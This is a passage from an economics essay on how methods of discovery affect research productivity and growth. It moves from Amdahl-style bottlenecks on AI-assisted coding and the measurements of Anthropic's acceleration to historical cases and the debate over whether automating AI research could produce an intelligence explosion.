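One explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI cannot speed up 10 of them. If AI did the rest instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the whole could go at most ten times faster. In general, if a share *f* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *s* times faster:

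overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

| Share of work that AI cannot speed up | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Demirer and co-authors found increases of 180 percent for coding and 30 percent for releases, which would fit this formula if coding were about 36 percent of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent. This estimate is rough because 180 percent is the top of their range and AI probably helps with some of the other work too.

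The same reasoning helps interpret a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. A comment on Kwa's post points out that if half of the work were not coding, and each project needed a fixed amount of both, total code could at most double. The eightfold rise therefore implies that AI also sped up the other work, that people write more code for each project, or that code can partly replace other work.

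The fixed share of the work shrinks as AI takes over more tasks, so a bottleneck need not be permanent. Models that only write code leave the design of experiments to people, but TasteVal suggests that AI can now do much of that work too. As the table shows, if the rest of the work is 100 times faster, cutting the fixed share from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the overall speed-up from about 9 times to about 50 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

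### AI's help and computing power

AI companies also progress by using more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But companies also use chips to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this use probably grew too. The argument uses a simple model in which progress depends on research labour, from people or AI, and on computing power for experiments:

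progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

Doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by 1.46 and doubling computing power alone multiplies it by 1.37. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong reason to give them more chips, since otherwise they would have more ideas than they could test. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, while METR puts it at 80 percent.

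Tadepalli's estimate is based on a company's incentives, so it is weaker evidence than data on how Anthropic divided its chips. METR planned to check how Anthropic split them between safety and other research, but the company withdrew that part of the assessment. That check would not have separated the chips used for experiments from those used for training.

In the growth equation, spending more on chips raises research effort, S, and can continue only as long as the company can buy more of them. AI raises the method term, α, when it gets more progress from the same staff and chips. TasteVal measures this kind of gain directly, because every run had the same limit on chip time. If a company's experiments became 2.3 times as efficient, Tadepalli's formula would imply about 1.45 times as much progress. This estimate assumes that results from one chip carry over to thousands, and that people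 had previously designed all the experiments without help from AI.

A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning research projects to its newest model or the previous one, with the same number of chips for each. Researchers would probably accept this more readily than working without AI. The trial would measure how much one generation of models adds to the work of building the next.

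## What the cases share and how they fit the record of growth

The nine methods of invention improved different parts of discovery, and researchers have measured the effects of some much more successfully than others. The table gives the best-supported estimate for each, which is often not the largest.

| Method | What it improved | Best measured effect | How long it lasted | Strength of evidence | Effect on national growth |
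|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental science in England | Testing ideas and sharing results | Works that borrowed twice as much between theory and practice scored 8 to 11% higher on innovativeness | From about 1740 to at least 1780, when the data end | Weak, associations only | Not isolated |
| Experiment stations | Long-running trials under local conditions | Brazil's farm productivity 110% higher | Still growing after decades, though the local advantage near US stations faded | Good locally, model-based nationally | 39% of Brazil's farm productivity growth, none known for a whole economy |
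| Hybrid corn breeding | Creating and selecting varieties | Yields 15 to 20% higher | A lasting one-time step, with further gains only from new hybrids | Good, but a chosen success | Not estimated |
| Randomized trials and statistics | Telling real effects from chance | Half as many plots needed to test three factors | Permanent | Mathematical proof for the saving, little on its wider effects | Not isolated |
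| Corporate laboratories | Teamwork on long problems | Patents 3.3 points more likely to be novel, against an average of 5.4% | Decades, until companies cut back their science after 1980 | Moderate | Not isolated |
| Peer review of papers | Checking and choosing results | Reviewers caught about 3 of 9 planted errors | Unknown | Good on errors, poor on discovery | Not estimated |
| Grant review | Choosing projects | 15% fewer citations for each 10 percentile points of worse score | Unknown | Moderate | Not estimated |
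| AI in science | Prediction, ranking and proof | Progress on 372 of about 4,000 mathematics problems | Too recent to tell | Strong in mathematics, moderate in biology | None found yet |
| AI in AI research | Coding and experiment design | Progress at one company about twice as fast | One year so far | Moderate, with much of the data withheld | None found yet |

### Late, local and flattening gains

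In most of the older cases the benefits came late. Farm research has the best data on delays. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) reports that the two standard models of the effects of farm research let one year's spending influence productivity for 35 or 50 years, with the largest effect many years after the spending. Studies of industrial research usually assume that the effects begin sooner and fade faster. Of 1,464 estimates in a review that the paper cites, 88 percent allowed no delay between research and its first results. Most also assumed that knowledge loses 15 percent of its value every year, so that half is gone in little more than four years. Such a study could understate the benefits of a method like the corporate laboratory, because much of the benefit would fall outside the years the study counts.

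The gains also tended to stay within one field or one kind of place. Breeders had to repeat hybridization for each climate, and Embrapa's results helped farms with the right soil. This limits the effect on national growth even when a method works very well. Farming produces about 1 percent of American output today, so doubling its productivity growth from 1.4 percent a year would add only about 0.014 points to economic growth. The same success a century ago, when farming's share was several times larger, would have added much more.

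Searching a fixed set of possibilities brings smaller and smaller gains, both in plant breeding and in the experiments that AI models now design. Methods that made results more reliable, such as registering trials in advance, probably also reduced the number of apparent discoveries, so counting discoveries underrates these methods.

### Faster search and recharge

The most important difference between the cases is whether a method searches the same possibilities faster or adds better ones. Peer review and grant panels can only select from what scientists submit, so even a perfect panel could do no better than choose the best applications. Better trial designs and AI ranking of drug candidates reduce the number of tests needed but don't increase the number of good candidates.

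Recharge gives researchers new possibilities to explore. Crop breeders gained from new genetic material as well as extra staff, and after AlphaFold, experimenters took on more proteins unlike any they already knew. Chemical theory eventually explained steel and let steelmakers improve it deliberately. The evidence for recharge is weaker than the evidence for faster search, partly because the benefits of recharge appear years later in other people's work, where they are hard to trace.

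Deep learning both screens molecules and predicts protein shapes, and its early results do not show which will matter more.

### One method leading to another

Some methods supplied the people, data or equipment from which the next one came.

| Earlier method | What followed | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Rothamsted begins field trials, 1843 | Rothamsted hires Fisher to analyse its records, 1919 | 76 |
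| General Electric opens its laboratory, 1900 | Bell Labs invents the transistor, 1947 | 47 |
| Transistor, 1947 | A neural network trained on graphics chips wins a leading image-recognition contest, 2012 | 65 |
| That contest, 2012 | Anthropic's progress begins to speed up, largely with AI's help, late 2025 | 13 |

The connection is closest at Rothamsted, where Fisher worked on the station's own harvest records and plots. The transistor came from a laboratory trying to improve telephone equipment, and computing was a by-product. Neural networks existed before 2012, but they needed far more powerful chips than earlier decades had.

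The last interval is by far the shortest, although the dates are partly a matter of choice. Counting from the first microprocessor in 1971 instead of the transistor would shorten a 65-year interval to 41 years. The list also leaves out methods that led to nothing, because people usually trace such chains backwards from a success.

A chain of inventions also does not show how much sooner the later method arrived because of the earlier one. In 1948, two German physicists working in Paris for a Westinghouse subsidiary built a device much like the transistor, apparently independently. Without Bell Labs, the device might have arrived only a year or two later, though the rest of the semiconductor industry might have been delayed longer.

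### Two percent a year

American income per person has grown by close to 2 percent a year since about 1870, enough to multiply it roughly twentyfold in 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones on the inventions of that period, which include electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. None of them visibly changed the long-run growth rate, though income swung widely around the trend during the Depression and the Second World War.

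Research effort rose enormously over the same period. Bloom and colleagues calculated the resulting research productivity, or growth per unit of effort.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) compares productivity growth in the whole US economy in each decade with research effort, measured as investment in research, software and creative works divided by the earnings of college graduates. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research productivity, which is productivity growth divided by effort, fell 41-fold. It fell by more than effort rose because productivity growth also dropped by almost half. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States would have had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

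National figures could mislead if the economy was adding products while the number of researchers working on each stayed the same, so Bloom and his co-authors also looked at single technologies.

| Field | Years | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, breeding research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
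| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout, but only because companies kept hiring more researchers. The rise in research is large in every version of the estimate, but the 18-fold figure depends on which research is counted. The narrowest industry-wide measure shows an 8-fold rise, while counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives about 350-fold, largely because Intel was tiny in 1971.

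Cotton is an exception to the decline, and the years of life saved per cancer trial rose until the mid-1980s before falling steeply. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reports similar declines among German and Chinese companies but a mixed record across Japanese industries. Some fields have gone for decades without research getting harder.

### Better tools and fewer drugs

Drug discovery is a hard test for methods of invention because its tools improved so much. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of roughly 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over part of the same period, chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many molecules per person, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion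 times faster.

Bloom and colleagues find a slower fall in drug research productivity, partly because they divide spending by wages, which rise faster than prices. On their measure, productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 and then recovered somewhat.

Scannell and his co-authors suggested several causes. A new drug has to improve on old ones that are now cheap and good. Regulators ask for more evidence, so some of the extra cost pays for reliability. Companies had also moved towards testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, which may predict a drug's effect on patients less well than older methods did.

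The breeding model shows how a faster test can leave a company with a slightly worse drug. Suppose the quality of molecules follows a bell curve, and a test's results have a 0.5 correlation with how well the molecules work in patients. The top scorer among 1,000 molecules will on average be 0.5 × 3.24, or 1.62, standard deviations better than a typical molecule. If a faster test allows the company to screen 10,000 molecules but has a correlation of only 0.4, the top scorer will on average be 0.4 × 3.85, or 1.54, standard deviations better.

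Slow steps elsewhere can also hold back the whole process. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls these "weak links" and points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. For example, a drug company with excellent molecules still has to wait to see whether patients get better.

The decline has levelled off recently, but this may not last. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review covering the 200 largest drug companies, describes the recent improvements as transient within a five-decade decline and puts the current cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion. Eroom's law shows that output per dollar fell for decades despite great improvements in particular tools, but it can't show how much further output would have fallen without them.

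### The choice of yardstick

Bloom and his co-authors count a 1 percent improvement as the same amount of progress at any level of technology. When they released their paper, DeLong (2017) asked in *Should-Read*, "why should that be the benchmark?" One could instead count equal absolute improvements as equal progress.

Measuring progress in absolute rather than percentage steps greatly changes some results. Technology that grows by 1.5 percent a year triples in 75 years, so a 1 percent step is now three times as large as it was. Measured in absolute steps, American research productivity has fallen about 14-fold since the 1930s instead of 41-fold. Corn yields at most doubled, so a 52-fold fall in percentage terms would still be at least 26-fold in absolute terms. But chips became about 3 million times denser while research effort rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher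 rose more than 100,000-fold.

Both measures are reasonable. Clancy defends percentages because people expect steady percentage gains in income, and because today's researchers have better computers and more knowledge, which ought to let them make larger advances. The absolute measure is useful for judging methods of invention because a researcher can achieve more every year while the growth rate stays flat.

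Clancy also considers the objection that much crop research now targets traits other than yield, such as resistance to pests or drought. This shift could explain the whole fall in corn research productivity only if the share of research devoted to yield had dropped by 83 to 95 percent, which seems unlikely.

Alston and Pardey accept that growth per unit of research has collapsed, and their own figures show a 38-fold fall between 1935 and 2005. But they object to calling this a fall in what researchers achieve. Pests adapt and old varieties become obsolete, so some research only replaces knowledge that has worn out. In their models, constant research spending eventually produces no growth because it all goes to maintenance, even though each dollar adds as much knowledge as before. The argument is weaker outside fields like farming, because a mathematical theorem doesn't wear out the way knowledge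 about crops clearly does.

### More ideas but less growth

Fort and colleagues question whether we can infer anything about ideas from slow growth. They found that patents per research dollar rose across all American companies, but not among the publicly traded ones that Bloom and his co-authors studied. A company that doubled its research spending could also expect a larger increase in patents, about 39 percent by the mid-2010s compared with about 20 percent in the late 1970s.

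Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that the number of "breakthrough" patents per research dollar has tripled. These are patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The essay attributes slow growth to markets in which productive companies no longer gain ground on weaker ones. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by Adam Ozimek and Fort's co-author Nathan Goldschlag, lists other possible causes, including the slower spread of ideas from leading companies, slower growth of the labour force, and large companies that use political connections to hold off rivals.

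The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Fort's group estimates that growth in companies' own patents accounted for 1 to 4 percentage points of their sales growth in each five-year period, with no upward trend, while research spending tripled. Three times the research for about the same growth is what Bloom and colleagues mean by falling research productivity. The trend is flat partly because of how Fort's group calculates growth, which gives a company its highest possible rate when it files its first patent. The group's data begin in 1977, so they can't explain the decline over the previous 40 years.

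Other economists explain the difficulty differently. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) find that patent applications per unit of research labour grew by about 1 percent a year from 1968 to 2019, and argue that researchers are short of equipment, not ideas. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds that American manufacturers got more from each research dollar between 1976 and 2018, but that their results went out of date faster as rivals overtook them. In that case, better methods could help every company and still add little to growth, because each company's gains would partly replace another's.

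### Why steady growth fits both weak and strong methods

A record in which technology grows by 1.5 percent a year while research effort grows by 4.5 percent would fit very different histories of invention.

| Yearly improvement in methods (α) | Total improvement in 75 years | How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | Long-run growth if methods had never improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 | 1.5% |
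| 1.5% | 3-fold | 4 | 1.1% |
| 4.5% | Nearly 30-fold | 6 | 0.75% |

Every row of the table gives the same path of national income. In the first row, laboratories, statistics and computers made researchers no more productive, and all the growth came from hiring more of them. In the last, these methods made research nearly 30 times as productive and accounted for half of all growth, but problems became harder so quickly that the growth rate never rose.

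Better methods don't have to offset harder problems exactly to keep growth steady for more than a century. The boost from any one method fades, and growth drifts down only slowly in the gaps between methods. As long as improvements keep coming at a fairly regular rate, growth stays near its long-run path.

New discoveries can also supply the offset. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes models in which every invention combines two earlier ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs are useful, there are soon 149 ideas and 11,026 pairs, and eventually more combinations than anyone could test. In a version by Jones, finding a combination that beats the best so far also gets explosively harder, which cancels out the explosive growth in combinations and leaves steady growth. This depends on researchers being able to pick out the promising combinations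 without testing them all, which better methods could make possible.

The cases make the first row of the table unlikely. Blocked and factorial trials get more information from the same land, and hybrid corn beat the old varieties in side-by-side trials. But the cases don't show whether methods across the whole economy improved by 1 percent a year or by 5. The largest gains came with large increases in spending, as at Embrapa, so they reflect both better methods and more effort. Economists could narrow the range by comparing industries that adopted the same method at different dates, such as computer simulation or automated testing, and checking whether research productivity fell more slowly in the early adopters. Fort's company records would be a good place to start because they cover many industries over more than 40 years.

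## Does the record count against compounding returns?

The history of discovery methods suggests an argument against an intelligence explosion, which has four steps.

1. People have greatly improved their methods of discovery many times.
2. Growth did not keep accelerating.
3. Improving the process of improvement therefore does not bring compounding returns.
4. AI that improves AI will not bring them either.

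The first step is sound, since hybrid breeding and factorial trials clearly made research more productive. The second is true of the United States since about 1870, but growth has accelerated over longer periods, as it did in England after 1600. Most of the disagreement is about the last two steps.

### Chollet's argument that science advances in a straight line

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science already improves itself but still advances at a roughly constant speed. Each discovery gives later researchers better tools and understanding. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold in 50 years. Yet Chollet's impression, which he does not support with measurements, is that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the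 50 years before.

To explain the pattern, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and took the most valuable set of discoveries they could make with it. On average, the first researcher collected 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246.

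Chollet then applied the idea to an AI that rewrites itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster but adds a fixed fraction less knowledge than the one before. If the first discovery adds 1 unit of knowledge and each later one adds half as much as the last, total knowledge can never pass 2 units. The AI's speed therefore levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress slows towards zero.

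The conclusion depends on Chollet's assumption about how fast the discoveries shrink. If they shrank slowly, the AI could speed up for a long time before it slowed down, and Chollet accepts that progress might accelerate at first. In a 2017 essay, Chollet added that many systems already improve themselves, such as robots that make better robots, but that bottlenecks elsewhere always hold them back.

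### Hanson's four jumps

Part of Robin Hanson's view also supports the sceptics. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), Hanson uses "meta-innovation" to mean improvements in how people try new things and spread the ones that work. Hanson argues that there has been little net meta-innovation since industrialization, because growth has been steady over that time. Writing and electronic computing did not visibly change the growth rate when they arrived.

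The other half is that four earlier changes each raised the growth rate enormously.

| Era | What doubled | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Largest brain size on Earth | 30 million years | From zero |
| Human culture | Population | 250,000 years | About 120-fold |
| Farming | Population | 1,000 years | About 240-fold |
| Industry | Economic output | 15 years | About 60-fold |

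Each era lasted roughly 7 to 20 doublings, and each transition between eras took much less time than one doubling in the earlier era. Hanson therefore expects another jump within about ten more doublings, or 150 years, after which the economy would double every few weeks or months. A 60-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time from today's 15 years to three months.

Three measurable jumps are weak evidence for a forecast, and the early figures rest on sparse data. Comparing brains, populations and output also assumes that they measure the same thing. But the jumps show that growth can accelerate sharply after a long steady period. Farming populations grew slowly for thousands of years before industry, and extrapolating from that growth would not have predicted the acceleration.

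Hanson thinks all four jumps came from better ways of spreading innovations, such as networks of scientists who shared techniques, and expects the fifth to come from the same source. AI that only invents faster would not fit that pattern, so Hanson's view does not clearly imply that AI will be the next jump.

### Yudkowsky's reply

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the record of science describes a different process from an AI improving itself. Science gives instructions to a human brain but cannot rewrite it. The first person to work out a correct rule for weighing evidence did not automatically start thinking by it. Scientists since the seventeenth century have had much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that understood its own design could change the part that does the thinking, then use the improved version to make the next change.

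Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He broadly accepts that science has recently advanced linearly, but blames how institutions organise it and the limits of human brains. Each new person has to learn everything from the start, while software can be copied. He also objects that world output has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks, because people found ways around them.

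Yudkowsky's examples include AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This undermines the claim that a single system cannot outdo the accumulated work of a civilization. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could quickly score millions of practice games. Much research lacks such a quick test.

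The reply gives reasons the past might mislead, but no measurements. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up only 50-fold, because experiments would not keep pace. An AI that can redesign itself could still find each redesign harder than the last, and progress would accelerate only if the AI's ability grew faster than the difficulty.

### Adding feedback to the growth equation

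The growth equation can express both sides of this dispute. In its original form, growth equals α × S^λ × A^(−β). Now suppose that better technology also improves the methods of research, so that α rises as A^m, and that it enlarges research effort, so that S rises as A^k. At m = 1, doubling technology makes each researcher twice as productive before allowing for harder problems. At k = 1, it doubles research effort. Putting both into the equation gives:

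growth rate of A = constant × A^(m + λk − β)

Each gain in technology raises the growth rate if the sum m + λk − β is positive, lowers it if the sum is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the sum is zero.

For most of the past two centuries, technology did not produce researchers. Their numbers grew because populations grew, more people went to university and governments and companies hired more of them. To describe this period, S can grow at its own rate while α still rises as A^m:

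growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(m − β)

Steady growth then requires that:

β − m = λ × (growth of research effort) / (growth of technology)

If λ is 1, effort grows by 4.5 percent a year and technology grows by 1.5 percent, then β − m is 3. The right-hand side is positive whenever effort is rising, so m must be smaller than β. Better methods have therefore not fully offset the increasing difficulty of problems. If they had, the large rise in American research effort since the 1930s would have raised growth, but growth fell.

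This supports a limited form of the third step of the sceptical argument. Improvements in method did not compound by themselves when people did the research. But we can infer only the difference between β and m from the record, not the size of either.

The fourth step does not follow, because it depends on k, which measures how much research effort rises with technology. When AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so each gain in technology also adds to research effort. Yudkowsky's point about copying is in effect a reason to expect a large k. With β − m at 3 and λ at 1, progress would accelerate if k were above 3. Each doubling of technology would double the growth rate at k = 4 and halve it at k = 2. Steady growth in the past is compatible with either value of k.

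### Partial and full automation of research

The record includes much automation, which might seem to count against a large k. Computers took over calculation, and machines now read DNA. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models research as many tasks that cannot easily replace each other, so the slowest ones hold back the rest.

In this model, as long as ideas get harder to find, automating some of the tasks once raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because growth again comes to depend on the people doing the remaining tasks. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently higher but steady, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which works much like hiring more researchers each year. Two hundred years of partial automation could therefore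 produce steady growth without any sign of what would happen once machines did every task.

Full automation removes the human limit, but Aghion and colleagues found that it causes an explosion only if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. They compare research to fishing, where AI might improve the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". In their example, people still produce ordinary goods, and the machines that do research increase in line with technology, so k is about 1. Progress then explodes if β is below 1, but it would fade at the net value of 3 for the whole American economy.

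If AI sets off an explosion, it is therefore more likely to start in a field where technology has improved quickly relative to the number of researchers. AI software is the main candidate.

### One example of each outcome

Eth and Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient. The same computers can then run two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. Each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last in the first case below, and one and a half times as many in the second.

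| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, fading case | Months, fading case | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months, accelerating case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both the fading case and the accelerating one. The number of researchers doubles each time, so growth fades if the work needed for the next doubling more than doubles, and accelerates if it grows by less than that. In the extended equation, m + λk − β is about −0.6 in the fading case and 0.4 in the accelerating one.

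The accelerating case would double infinitely many times in 8 months, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to stop the acceleration first, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. If the first doubling took one month and each later one took 35 percent longer, software would improve about 30-fold in 300 days. So even if the sceptical argument is correct, a very disruptive year is still possible.

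### Estimates for AI software

Researchers summarise the balance in one number, the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is how many times software quality doubles when total research on it doubles. In the equation, *r* is λ/(β − m). If AI does all the research and doubling software quality doubles the AI workforce (k = 1), progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. For the whole American economy, *r* is about one third.

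Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, has estimated *r* for several kinds of software. The Epoch figures in the table below come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, gives another estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent one and collects the others.

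| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | None given | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with a fixed stock of chips |

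Most central values are above 1, but only one range is entirely above it. All are well above the figure for the whole economy, so a sceptic cannot simply assume that the result for national growth applies here.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply after full automation. They used averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for the net difficulty, which would make each doubling of software quality take 76 percent as long as the last. If quality doubled every 4.5 months at the start, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

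That average for λ is a reason for caution, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, when duplicated work should make it less than double. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they may count some progress that came from extra chips as the work of researchers. Both problems would make *r* look too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make *r* look too low.

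Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. A single *r* combines the two. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the tasks left to people become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

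Efficiency has been improving about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete about half the time, which have doubled in length about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work people still do, and that less than half of the growth in task length came from software and the rest from more computing power. These estimates give returns on capability of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

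Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and 49 percent of the draws produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, since the ranges only span the published evidence. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency improvement. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for that rate produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. AI companies could narrow this uncertainty considerably by publishing how quickly the cost of running their models falls at a fixed level of performance.

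### Computing power as a limit

The estimates above mostly count only researchers as an input to research, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, considered what happens if researchers and chips cannot easily replace each other. With a fixed number of chips, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. In the equation, k falls to zero, and progress accelerates only if m is larger than β. If m is larger than β, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

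The record of national growth counts against this condition. If computing power is a hard limit, the sceptical conclusion is right for AI too, because extra AI researchers no longer matter. The limit might be milder. In the formula from earlier work that gives researchers a weight of 0.55 and experimental computing power 0.45, progress never stops responding to extra researchers, but k falls from 1 to 0.55. Acceleration then requires *r* to be above about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is just above that threshold, and the other central values are below it.

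The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, under a third formula, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. That would still compress a year's progress into 12 days, at least until ideas became harder to find.

Better software may also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would ease the limit without new chips. But Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, the limit is much weaker. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale is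 easier than finding out whether a new design works at that scale.

Training a leading model can also take three months or more, no matter how many researchers are waiting for it. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave room for a model ten times larger. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

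Taking such obstacles into account, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates are judgements based on a model. The measured doubling of Anthropic's pace does not show whether returns compound, because a single improvement in method would also make progress jump at first and then fade. A better test would be whether the pace keeps rising over several generations of models while the number of chips and staff grows no faster than before.

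### Two forecasts from November 2026

Well-informed people still disagree widely about when any of this might happen. On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics.

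Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had also led the table's study of computer chess, the only study there with a central value below 1.

Patel's extrapolation from mathematics is strongest for the parts of AI research where a computer can check the result quickly, as it can check a proof or measure whether a change to a model raised its test score. The extrapolation is weakest for deciding what to work on, and Jaffe and Sherburn's tests suggest that AI does worse when it cannot see how its work will be scored.
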